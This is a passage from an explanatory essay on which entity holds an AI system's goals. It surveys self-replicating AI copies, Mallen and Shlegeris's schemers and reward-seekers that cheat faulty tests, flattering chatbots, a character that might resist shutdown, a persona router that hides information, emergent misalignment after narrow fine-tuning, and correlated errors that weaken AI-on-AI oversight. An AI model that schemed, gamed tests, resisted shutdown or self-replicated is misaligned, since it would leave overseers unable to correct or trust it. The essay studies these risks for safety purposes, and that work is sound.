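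Breeders can also do harm when they get exactly the trait they select for. Pugs struggle to breathe because people kept choosing flatter faces, though nobody wanted that result. An AI company that selects for high user ratings could similarly end up with a system that flatters its users. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that a domesticated system can still be dangerous, since an army could breed AI systems to be lethal.

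*Evolvable AI*, by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, makes a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without that control. Boudry welcomed the distinction in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) but argued that uncontrolled evolution is further off than they suggest. He made the same case in a commentary in the journal that published their paper.

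In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered that commentary by arguing that breeding can go wrong too. As AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour, which makes rare disasters hard to rule out. A test of 1,000 tasks, for example, has a 90% chance of missing a fault that appears once in 10,000 tasks. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers to do so.

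As Müller and colleagues concede, this copying is not yet a result of evolution. Selection cannot act on identical copies, and copies that defenders quickly delete leave no descendants. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for measurable thresholds between the two scenarios. One candidate is the measure epidemiologists use for a virus, which here would be the average number of further copies each rogue copy makes before someone removes it. If that number is 1.5, one copy becomes about 58 after ten rounds, while at 0.8 the population dies out.

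Müller and his co-authors want people to keep central control of AI reproduction. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, one of the institutes involved, says this control should be absolute and complete. That seems hard to achieve when anyone can download the weights of many capable models. A less ambitious and probably more practical goal is to keep the average number of further copies produced from each copy below one.

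AI systems differ from organisms in other ways too. Unlike a blacksmith's children, who don't inherit his muscles, a new AI model can inherit what an earlier one learned. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls this Lamarckian evolution, and also describes an agent-directed form, in which AI agents control how much effort goes into searching for improvements. Companies also copy ideas from competitors and can redesign a system from scratch, whereas evolution mostly makes small changes. These differences could let AI systems change faster and with foresight, which would make predictions based on blind selection less reliable.

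If alignment means that people can live with the traits that spread, it concerns a whole series of systems. Suppose each version of a chatbot flatters its users 1% more than the last, and testers reject a version only if it flatters users over 5% more than the one before. Every version passes, but after 50 versions the chatbot is 64% more flattering than it was at the start.

### Which motives survive training

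Selection also occurs inside a single company, during training. In *The Behavioral Selection Model for Predicting AI Motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argue that training favours a motive to the extent that the motive causes behaviour that gets it selected. They use "selected" broadly, to mean gaining influence over how the deployed system behaves.

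When a model is trained to write code and rewarded for passing tests, different motivations can lead to high reward. A model that wants to help its users will write good code and usually pass. A model that wants reward for its own sake will usually pass too. A third might want something unrelated and pass the tests so that the company is more likely to deploy it, after which it can pursue its real aim. Mallen and Shlegeris call this third kind a schemer. They also allow for mixtures of narrower impulses that happen to add up to high reward.

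Now suppose 2% of the tests are faulty and can be passed only by cheating. The helpful model refuses to cheat and loses those points. If motives spread in proportion to reward, the odds of reward-seeking over helpfulness grow by a factor of 1 / 0.98 each round, and about 7.5 over 100 rounds. A company that wants helpful models therefore has a strong reason to fix even a small number of bad tests.

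Fixing the tests would not favor the reward-seeker over the schemer. Both do whatever scores best, so the ratio between them stays the same. Which one a company gets then depends on which motives a network learns more easily to begin with. Mallen and Shlegeris treat this as a prior that selection acts on, and nobody has a good way to measure it.

The picture of motives spreading through a population is a simplification, because training usually adjusts the weights of a single network. Helpfulness and reward-seeking may therefore coexist in one model and guide its behavior in different situations. The picture is more useful for checking other arguments than for forecasting. Someone who claims that training will produce a particular motive has to explain why that motive earns more reward than the alternatives, or why it was more common to begin with.

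This also clarifies what it means for a training process to pass Kenton and colleagues' test of agency. A process that selects for reward resembles natural selection in Okasha's account, and the network it produces resembles the organism. The network's goal can differ from what the process selects for, as it did in the video-game agents that ran past the coin they had been trained to reach.

### Why identical systems fail together

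In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American maize crop. Most of the country's maize carried the same genetic trait, which saved seed companies labour but made the plants vulnerable to the fungus. Hendrycks points out that farmers plant different varieties to reduce this risk, and expects varied populations of AI agents to be more resilient too.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that uniformity can do harm even without a shock such as a crop disease. In their model, firms compete to hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own interviewers or with a shared program that is more accurate than any firm's interviewers. Every firm may then do best by using the program, even though all of them would hire better people if none used it.

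A small example with invented numbers shows how. Two firms each hire one of three candidates, in random order, and one candidate is a star. The program ranks her first with probability 0.5, and second or third with probability 0.25 each. A firm's interviewers rank her first with probability 0.45, and second or third with probability 0.275 each. These are a firm's chances of hiring her:

| | Other firm uses the program | Other firm uses interviewers |
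|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the program | 37.5% | 42.2% |
| Firm uses interviewers | 37.2% | 38.7% |

The program is the better choice whatever the other firm does, so both firms adopt it, and each has a 37.5% chance of hiring the star. With interviewers, each would have had a 38.7% chance. If the program ranks the star last, both firms miss her, whereas a second set of interviewers would evaluate the remaining candidates independently. The firms are in a social dilemma, and so is the star, who has a 25% chance of being rejected by both firms because of a single mistake.

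Using models from different companies would solve this if their mistakes were independent. Elliot Kim and colleagues tested that with more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed. The researchers also simulated a job market in which models screened CVs, and found effects like those Kleinberg and Raghavan had predicted.

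Models also give similar answers to open-ended requests. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues compared more than 70 models on requests with many good answers. They asked 25 of the models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers fell into two groups, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Similar metaphors are harmless, but if millions of people ask for business plans or essay topics, a narrow range of suggestions could make their work more alike. The metaphors don't show that the models would make the same mistake in a medical diagnosis. Kim and colleagues' results are better evidence for that.

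Correlated errors also weaken safety methods that use one model to check another. Hendrycks calls it an iron law that a group of AI systems is more accurate than a single one. If three models are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is no more accurate than one model. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled the judge, and that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

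By this standard, a resilient system is aligned if the people who rely on it still get what they need when part of it fails. An auditor applying the standard to a hospital would want to know how often its diagnostic tools are wrong about the same patients, even if the tools came from three different suppliers.

Resilience can also harm people, as when a network of fraudulent agents survives the loss of any one server. Uniformity can be an advantage in software because a company that finds a flaw in its model can correct every copy within hours, whereas a farmer can't repair a field of diseased maize. But a faulty correction can spread just as quickly. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Sending each update to a few machines first is slower, but it leaves the other machines unchanged until the company can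 see whether the update works.

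## Which entity the goal belongs to

When a company updates an AI system, it usually changes one part and keeps the rest. A bank might replace the network behind its chatbot but keep the chatbot's name, instructions and stored notes on each customer. Whether the chatbot still has the goal it had before the update depends on which of these things the goal belonged to.

Suppose the old chatbot had been closing complaints before resolving them. Someone who says that "the AI" wanted to get rid of customers could be making a claim about any of five bearers, or possible owners of the goal:

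- The trained network, if it closes complaints early whatever name and instructions it runs under.
- The persona, if the instructions describe a brisk clerk and the same network would take its time when playing a patient one.
- The network together with its tools and memory, if it hurries only because an old note in the memory tells it to keep conversations short.
- The training process, if it rewarded short conversations and the network merely picked up habits that produce them.
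- A group of agents, if each passes hard complaints to the next and every transfer closes a ticket, though no agent is trying to close any.

The bank would rewrite the instructions in the second case, delete a note in the third and change the rules for transfers in the last. The bank can't use any of the five frames to choose between these remedies until someone specifies which entity's behaviour the frame is describing.

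In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) considers whether free will would belong to the computer, the software or something else. He assigns it to the AI system as a whole, just as we say that a person, not her brain, makes choices. He also gives a test for whether a state of a system controls an action. The action must not happen without the state, and it must still happen in similar circumstances when the state is present. List's intention to vote "yes" in a committee passes, because he raises his arm only when he has that intention, and does so reliably. The exact pattern of his firing neurons fails, because a slightly different pattern would also have raised his arm.

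The bank could use this test. If deleting the note stops the chatbot from closing complaints early, and giving the note to a fresh copy makes that copy close them early too, the goal belongs to the system that includes the memory, and testing the network alone would not have found it.

### A network that plays characters

The distinction between network and persona comes from the idea of role play, which *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applies to chatbots. A language model learns to continue text the way similar text continues in its training data. If the text so far describes a helpful assistant and then gives a user's question, the most likely continuation is the reply such an assistant would give. The network and the procedure that draws words from it together form a simulator, and the assistant is one of many characters it can simulate.

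Several characters can fit a conversation so far, and the simulator narrows them down with each new line rather than choosing one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to a game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object before the first question, but a chatbot may not have settled on one. If the player gives up, asks for the answer and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers.

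On this view the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, though a character it plays can appear to have them. A chatbot that threatens a user is playing someone who makes threats, and the threat does not reveal any wishes of the network itself. Role-played behaviour can still do real harm. As Shanahan and colleagues point out, a user who sends money to a role-played fraudster has still lost the money.

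A character with an instinct for survival might try to preserve the servers, the process that runs every current conversation, a single conversation, or a saved state that someone could restart later. Its behavior would depend on which of these it identified with. A character that identified with its saved state would have no reason to resist a shutdown as long as the file was safe, but one that identified with the current conversation would.

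Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models, which have learned only to predict text. They said further training might start to break down the distinction between simulator and character. Nearly every chatbot people use has had such training.

### What may lie behind the Assistant

*The Persona Selection Model*, by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), extends the idea to these chatbots. It proposes that a network learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. To predict what a training example will teach, one asks what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. Training on the example then makes the Assistant more like that character.

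A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It is hard to see why any developer would reward this claim, but a network that draws on human characters to play the Assistant could easily produce it.

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant is the only source of goals in the finished system. They describe a range of views. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other, the network is an alien agent wearing the Assistant as a mask. AI researchers call this agent a shoggoth, after a fictional monster. In between, the network might contain a simple router that learns which character to present. If developers trained a chatbot to keep users engaged, the router could learn to switch characters whenever a user seemed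 bored. The system would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters had that goal.

A router could also deceive people without any character telling a lie. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might learn to play an honest Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know the answer, so an examiner who tested each character's honesty would pass them both, even though the system would be hiding information from the user.

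The evidence doesn't settle which view is right. Outside the chat format, finished models mostly continue text as base models do. For example, Claude Opus 4.6, given a bare request for a poem about cats, continued it as part of a data file. This counts against a strong form of the shoggoth view, since we might expect an agent with its own goals to pursue them outside the chat format too.

Another experiment counts against the view that a finished model only predicts text. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in the user's voice that promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it liked if a coin landed heads and a harmful task it disliked if the coin landed tails. When they had the model continue the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of the test, the base model typically wrote the two about equally often. The finished model's preference matches the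 Assistant's, so it is poor evidence of an alien goal, but it affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing.

### Narrow training, broad misconduct

Changing a model's training is a better test of whether goals belong to the network or the persona. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o further training (fine-tuning) on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The resulting model recommended enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's.

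The effect does not require training on code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user wanted cash quickly, the model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Models trained on correct advice did not make such suggestions.

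Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the experiment on four open models. They used 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice in each of three fields, and then asked each model eight unrelated questions 30 times. The figures are the percentages of answers that a grading model judged both coherent and misaligned:

| Model | After bad medical advice | After bad legal advice | After bad security advice |
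|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9 | 23.8 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5 | 16.7 | 18.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0 | 25.4 | 27.1 |

When the researchers trained the same models on good advice in the same fields, the rate never exceeded 0.42%, or one answer in 240.

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into separate patterns called features. Of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned versions suppressed those answers. The feature therefore passes both halves of List's test for control,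 at least approximately.

The open models gave more mixed results. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time without any harmful training, compared with the 35% that harmful training had produced. In the other three models, features that the researchers picked at random from the same pool had almost no effect. But weakening the features that most strongly induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it, so a feature that can cause misconduct may not be what caused it in a particular model.

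### Did the goal change, or the character?

The network's misconduct after fine-tuning shows little sign of serving a recognisable end. We would expect such an end if fine-tuning had given the network a new goal. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes misalignment that is broad but uneven across questions. Strengthening three different features in Gemma 2 led it to answer the same prompt with a dictator's boast, a lecture on how men and women should behave, and a call for mass mobilisation. These answers seem more like things unpleasant characters would say than steps in a plan.

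The effect of changing the prompts is stronger evidence. If the prompts in the training data ask for insecure code, the model learns from essentially the same code but does not become broadly misaligned. Someone who inserts flaws that nobody asked for is probably malicious or careless, while someone who writes them on request is following instructions. The prompts should therefore matter if training teaches the network what kind of character it is playing, but their effect is harder to explain if writing flawed code simply gives the network a goal of doing harm.

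When Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned other personas, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT". The reward was a single number for each answer, so it could hardly have specified a whole personality. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training drew on something the network could already represent. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues report that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards.

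Fine-tuning on text about villains is apparently not enough, though. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The network may learn little about how the Assistant behaves from a story about a villain, and much more from an answer given in the Assistant's place. Another explanation, which Vetter and colleagues leave open, is that something about model-written phrasing matters.

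Overall, a change in the character explains these results better than the network acquiring a new goal. But characters can have goals, and one that wants to rule the world has different goals from a helpful assistant. If goals belong to the persona, then the engineers' changes to the weights changed both the character and its goals. If they belong to the network, and the network is like an operating system, then the same changes to the weights changed no goal, because the network had none.

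The repair is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. If the Assistant is the only source of goals, this training may have cured the model. If something behind the Assistant had acquired a goal, the training might only have hidden that goal behind the Assistant's good behavior again. Repeating the original questions could not distinguish these possibilities, because both predict good answers. An investigator would need other evidence, such as how the repaired model behaves in long tasks or outside the chat format.

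### When a group counts as an agent

A goal could also belong to something larger than any one system. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and the philosopher Philip Pettit apply the same conditions to groups as to individuals. An agent has states that represent how things are and states that represent how it wants them to be, and it can act on the first to pursue the second. A group can meet these conditions if its organisation gives it reasonably consistent views to act on, which can be hard to achieve even when each member's views are consistent.

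Suppose three AI reviewers vote on whether to approve a drug. All three accept that they should approve it if and only if it is both effective and safe.

| | Is it effective? | Is it safe? | Approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer's answers are consistent, but majorities hold that the drug is effective, that it is safe, and that the panel should reject it. Better reviewers might not solve the problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that any voting procedure can produce such results if it accepts every consistent set of individual views, treats all members alike, and decides each question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.

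The panel could vote only on effectiveness and safety and derive its decision from those two votes. It would then be consistent and would approve the drug, although two of its three members oppose approval. So a well-organised group can hold a view that most of its members reject, and nobody could discover that view by interviewing the members one at a time.

The reverse can happen too. If one reviewer always votes yes and another always votes no, their votes cancel out and the third reviewer decides each question. The panel is then as good as its one competent member, even though the other two never look at the evidence.

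### A theory for wholes and parts

Competitors can treat a company as one agent, while its managers treat it as a collection of agents. Jan Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* (2024) calls for a mathematical theory of such systems, in which both the whole and its parts count as agents under roughly Dennett's test.

Kulveit has three requirements for the theory. It must represent wholes and parts as the same kind of mathematical object, which rules out a theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract. It must be able to describe real situations, such as conflict between levels or a whole that gains agency at its parts' expense. And the objects must have something like beliefs and goals. He would also like the theory to express whether a whole is kind to its parts. Active inference appeals to him because it treats almost everything as a belief, but he doesn't claim to have the theory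 yet.

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, supply part of what he wants. A Cartesian frame is one way of cutting the world into an agent and an environment. It has a set A of acts open to the agent, a set E of states of the environment, and a rule that gives the outcome a · e for every act a and state e. Suppose two robots have to lift a table:

| | Robot 2 lifts | Robot 2 waits |
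|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 lifts | Table rises | Table tips |
| Robot 1 waits | Table tips | Table stays put |

If robot 1 is the agent, the rows are its acts and robot 2 is part of the environment. Swapping rows and columns makes robot 2 the agent. If the pair is the agent, it has four acts, one for each cell, and it can ensure that the table rises, which neither robot can do alone. Garrabrant and colleagues can thus apply the same standard of rationality to a group and to its members. Abel and colleagues' boundary becomes an explicit mathematical choice, although the mathematics does not determine where to draw it. Kulveit objects that these mathematical objects represent actions better than beliefs or goals.

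A reader commenting on Kulveit's proposal tries to add goals to it with a toy model. In the model, a choice shows intent if some combination of beliefs and utilities makes it the single best option. Two agents each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin. If both toss, the first agent might want the coins to match but expect the second to show the opposite of whichever side it picks. Tossing is then its best option, because it gives an even chance of a match, and similar reasoning applies to the second agent. But no goal makes tossing uniquely best for the pair, because two tosses produce each of the four results equally often, and the pair could do at least as well by choosing the result it values most. Each agent can therefore have a goal even though the pair has none.

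### More than the sum of its agents

Christoph Riedl proposed a measurement for real groups in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025). It asks whether the agents' joint behaviour carries information about what happens next that no agent's behaviour carries alone. Suppose two agents each write 0 or 1 at random, and the group succeeds if the digits differ. Someone who sees one digit still gives success a probability of one half, while someone who sees both knows the result. In symbols,

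I(X₁; Y) = I(X₂; Y) = 0, but I(X₁, X₂; Y) = 1 bit,

where X₁ and X₂ are the digits, Y is the result and I is the information that one gives about the other. Riedl calls such information synergy.

He tested groups of language-model agents on a guessing game in which their numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not talk to one another and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. With basic instructions, the groups showed synergy over time but little coordination. Giving each agent a persona produced stable differences between agents. When he also prompted them to think about what the others might do, their contributions began to complement one another in pursuit of the target.

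A few words in the prompt can therefore determine whether the same kind of agents form a loose collection or something more integrated. Synergy alone doesn't make a group an agent, because a system with no goals, such as two digits and a rule for comparing them, can also have it. The complementary contributions are better evidence of group agency, though the experimenter gave the agents their shared target. To show that the group had a goal of its own, one could remove a member and see whether the others adjusted to keep reaching the target.

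The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 raises the same question, because the agents adopted a goal that another agent had supplied. The goal might have belonged to that first agent, to each agent that adopted it, or to the group. If the others would have continued after the first agent stopped, the goal was no longer only the first agent's. If the effort would have survived the replacement of any member, there is a good case for attributing the goal to the group as well. It can belong to more than one of these, just as a soldier and an army can both be trying to take a town. Levine notes that investigators relied on the agents' written reasoning. That is better evidence of what individual agents were pursuing than of what the group would have done without particular members.

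### Carrying a result from one bearer to another

Most conversations with a chatbot test its persona. If the Assistant behaves well in a thousand of them, that is good evidence that it will behave well in similar conversations. To apply the result to the whole system, a developer has to argue that nothing outside the persona affects what the system does. *The Persona Selection Model* gives some reasons to expect this, including that reusing a character is an easy way for a network to learn its task, but it expects one of those reasons to weaken as developers do more post-training. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* similarly argues that the effects of training methods depend on how much of a model's behaviour its persona explains.

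Even a result about the persona may not hold for long. Marks and colleagues cite work in which emotional conversations made models drift from the Assistant's usual character. A developer who tested only short, businesslike exchanges would need a reason to think the model still plays the same character after three hours with a distressed user.

Other steps need different arguments. A reward that correctly describes what the developer wants is part of the training process, and the network can still learn something else, as the video-game agents that ran past the coin did. Good behaviour by each agent is weak evidence that a group of them will behave well, so the group needs to be tested with the prompts and voting rules it will use. Good results from a group also don't show that each member is reliable. The drug panel with one competent reviewer would pass a test of its decisions, but a hospital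 that hired one of the other two to work alone would get a reviewer that ignores the evidence.

The bank has replaced its network and kept everything else. If nobody has changed the stored notes, it can reuse last year's check that they contain no bad instructions. It can't assume that the polite clerk is the same character as before, because a different network now generates the clerk's replies and may have learned something different about how such a clerk would handle a tedious complaint.

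## One AI system judged under five frames

Once an observer has chosen which entity to judge, she can apply all five frames to it and compare the results. The following example and its numbers are invented.

Three firms draw water from the same reservoir. A copy of the same AI model runs each firm, and every week it chooses between low use (1 unit) and high use (2 units). If x is a firm's own use and X is the total use of all three, the firm earns

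10 + 2x − X.

A firm that moves from low to high use gains 2 from the extra unit and loses 1 because total use has risen, so it ends up 1 better off whatever the other firms do. But the extra unit also makes each of the other two firms lose 1.

| Firms on high use | Each high user earns | Each low user earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9 | 27 |
| One | 10 | 8 | 26 |
| Two | 9 | 7 | 25 |
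| Three | 8 | – | 24 |

So far, all three models have chosen high use every week.

From the intentional stance, assuming that each model wants profit predicts every choice it makes. The owners also want profit, so they would endorse that desire. A decision theorist adds that each choice was the best available. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, which scores how well a goal predicts behaviour, is 0.69 for each model, the maximum. An economist finds that each model serves its principal, the owner, because no owner could earn more by changing only her own model's choice.

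The other two frames give worse results. A researcher who studies cooperation compares the total of 24 with the best possible total of 27, which gives a price of anarchy of 27 / 24 = 1.125. Every owner would be better off if all three models chose low use.

A biologist looks at what could stop the firms. Suppose an unusual input has a 0.05 probability of stopping a model in any week. The copies are identical and receive the same inputs, so all three stop together with probability 0.05. If their faults were independent, that probability would be 0.05³ = 0.000125. A complete stoppage is therefore 400 times as likely with identical copies, happening about once in 20 weeks instead of once in 8,000.

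The one advantage of identical copies is that at least one firm stops in only 5% of weeks, compared with about 14% if their faults were independent. A town would therefore prefer the copies if it needs all three firms running, but not if it can manage with one.

### A charge on high use

Suppose a regulator charges each firm 2 for every week of high use. High use now earns a firm 1 less than low use, so a profit-maximising model switches to low use. Each firm then earns 9, for a total of 27, and no firm pays the charge.

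But the models might have picked up a habit of choosing high use in training, where it happened to be profitable, without ever maximising anything. Such models would keep choosing high use after the charge. Each firm would earn 8 − 2 = 6, and the total would still be 24, including the 6 that the regulator collects. Before the charge, nobody could have distinguished these models from the optimisers by their choices, profits or goal-directedness.

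The goal-directedness score does not distinguish the two kinds of model after the charge either. A model acting from habit now picks the less profitable option every time, but the measure is unsigned, so the score is still 0.69. A signed version would give −0.69 for these weeks, but it would have given both kinds of model +0.69 before the charge.

Suppose the two periods are scored together, with the charge applying in half the weeks and the models' inputs showing which ones. A prediction based on profit must assume the same level of competence in every week. The optimiser makes the best choice every time and scores 0.69. The habit makes the best choice in half the weeks and the worst in the other half, so no assumption about competence predicts it better than a coin toss, and it scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might separate true goals from ones that merely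 fit behaviour in one setting, but they leave this to future work.

The charge has to be large enough to make high use the worse choice. With a charge of 0.5, high use would still be better, and both kinds of model would continue with it.

A model might also ignore the charge because it wants water for its own sake. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a choice affects a result only through an intermediate variable, a system is at least as goal-directed toward that variable as toward the result. Here the choice affects profit only through the amount of water, so before the charge, "it wants water" scored as well as "it wants profit". To distinguish a desire for water from a habit, an engineer could swap the two settings, so that the one that used to draw 2 units now draws 1. A model that wants water will then change its setting, while a model with a habit will not. A third possibility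 is that the model wants profit but has not understood that the charge applies to it, in which case someone should explain the charge before retraining the model.

The shared fault remains in every case. Three optimisers on low use still stop together with probability 0.05, and so do three models with a habit.

### Which verdicts follow from which

Only one of the verdicts directly implies another. If a model always makes the most profitable choice, and there is never a tie, then "it wants profit" predicts everything it does. The first two passes in the example therefore rest on the same evidence, and the second adds little to the first. The reverse does not hold, since "it wants cheese" predicted the mouse's behavior fairly well even though the mouse went to the cheese only 80% of the time and so was not optimal.

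To conclude that the model serves its owner because it maximises profit, we must also assume that profit is what the owner wants. The same choices would badly serve an owner who also wanted to keep the reservoir full for a dry summer.

Each controller can serve its owner well without the group getting a good result, as in the case where the total is 24. A good group result also doesn't show that the members have goals, since three broken controllers stuck on low use would bring the total to 27.

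None of these verdicts implies anything about the fault, because the fault's probability is not in the formula for earnings. An analyst could work out every choice and profit without learning whether the firms will stop together.

### What each kind of evidence can expose

A developer would probably test a single copy before selling it. With one firm on the reservoir, total use equals the firm's own use, so it earns 10 + x, which is 11 for low use and 12 for high. High use is therefore best for everyone in the test. With two firms, their combined earnings are 20 whatever they choose. High use reduces combined earnings only when there are three or more firms.

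This is a simple case of a problem that the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton, both at the University of Michigan, raise in their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025). They point out that interactions among several agents can produce effects that do not appear when researchers test each agent alone.

A trial in which one firm cuts its use would also mislead that firm's owner. Her earnings would fall from 8 to 7, and she would probably call the trial a failure. Her two competitors would each go from 8 to 9, so the total would rise. She could find out that a total of 27 is possible only if all three firms changed their use or she knew the formula.

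| Evidence | Failure it can expose | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A record of one firm's choices | The model often misses the profitable option | The model is repeating a habit |
| A change in what high use pays | The model does not respond to profit | All three copies share a fault |
| Earnings of all three firms at different levels of use | The firms lose 3 a week between them | The good or bad total comes from habits |
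| The same unusual inputs, given to every copy | The copies stop together | Ordinary use is too high |

A long enough record would also reveal the shared fault, since three simultaneous stoppages would be very unlikely if the faults were independent, but by then the town would already have lost its water. There is also about a 5% chance of no fault in 60 weeks (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046).

### Remedies that need another frame's test

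The charge is an economist's remedy for a failure of cooperation, and it works only if the models respond to profit. The causal test can be used to find out whether they do, by checking whether a system changes its policy when its actions have different effects. A regulator who skipped that test could keep raising the charge and collecting more money while the reservoir stayed just as low.

A valve that limits each firm to 1 unit would work better for a model with a habit. It would also restrain an optimiser, but less reliably, because an optimiser still gains 1 for every week it gets around the limit, perhaps by registering a second firm. The optimiser is therefore easier to steer with prices than the model with a habit, but may be harder to confine.

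The biologist's remedy is to run the three firms on different models. This helps only if the new models make different mistakes, and many large models make similar ones. Switching models also makes the regulator's earlier test out of date for every firm that switches, since the new model may respond differently to the charge.

Using models from three suppliers could have another drawback. If identical copies recognised one another and each assumed that the others would choose as it did, each would compare 9 for low use with 8 for high use and choose low use even without a charge. Models from different suppliers have less reason to assume this, so although the owners would be safer from a complete stoppage, they might depend more on the regulator to prevent overuse.

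### "Only ways of talking"

The reservoir's level does not depend on whether anyone calls the models believers, maximisers or organisms, so a critic could conclude that the frames are only ways of talking and change nothing in the system.

*Agency in Physics* (2020) makes this view precise by treating agency as a way of describing events, in which the agent is whichever system has physical causes that the description leaves out. For example, physicists often explain what a gas does if someone pushes a piston, but the physics would be the same if the push came from air that the wind drives down a mountainside. "If an agent acts on the gas like this" therefore means only "if something interacts with the gas like this".

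The same translation works for the reservoir. "It wants profit" becomes "if high use pays less, the model will draw less". This is true of the optimiser and false of the habit, even if no regulator ever imposes a charge. So the difference between the two remains when we stop using the word "wants".

The choice of description also affects what people do. In Hallgren's example of the antibiotic-resistant bacteria, a cognitive scientist who denies that they have strategies would expect any treatment aimed at their strategic thinking to fail, and would target their chemical signals instead. Someone who thinks the water models maximise profit will try a charge, while someone who thinks they have a habit will retrain them. At most one of these will work at the first attempt, depending on the system.

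The critic is right about frames that add no predictions. People who stare at a regular grid of dots see clusters form and dissolve, although the grid contains no clusters and seeing them doesn't help predict where the next dot is. If two frames always led to the same predictions and the same interventions, choosing between them would be as arbitrary as choosing between those clusters.

### Could one frame be fundamental?

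Someone could accept all this and still think that one description underlies the others. In the example, that description consists of the formula for earnings, the three policies and the joint probability of faults, which together contain every fact the five verdicts depend on.

This works because the example has few parts. Someone describing a real water company has to decide what to include, and the frames give reasons to include things. A decision theorist could express both failures by extending a model's utility function to cover its neighbours' earnings and the chance that all three firms stop together, but would first need to think of the neighbours and the shared fault.

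The full description also doesn't include a standard for judging the outcome. Someone who cares about all three firms would consider a total of 24 a failure, but someone who cares only about a village that floods when the reservoir is too full might prefer high water use.

Kagan and colleagues propose a test based on how a system processes information. It might show that the optimiser has a capacity that the habit lacks, but it would not show that three optimisers use too much water.

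A comparison with the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis seems more promising. As Abel and colleagues note, Marr argued that we should study a process such as vision at three levels: what it computes, the algorithm it uses, and the hardware that runs the algorithm. The overuse of the reservoir is easiest to find at the first level, because it follows from each model's goal. The shared fault could be in the algorithm or the hardware, and an engineer could repair it without changing those goals.

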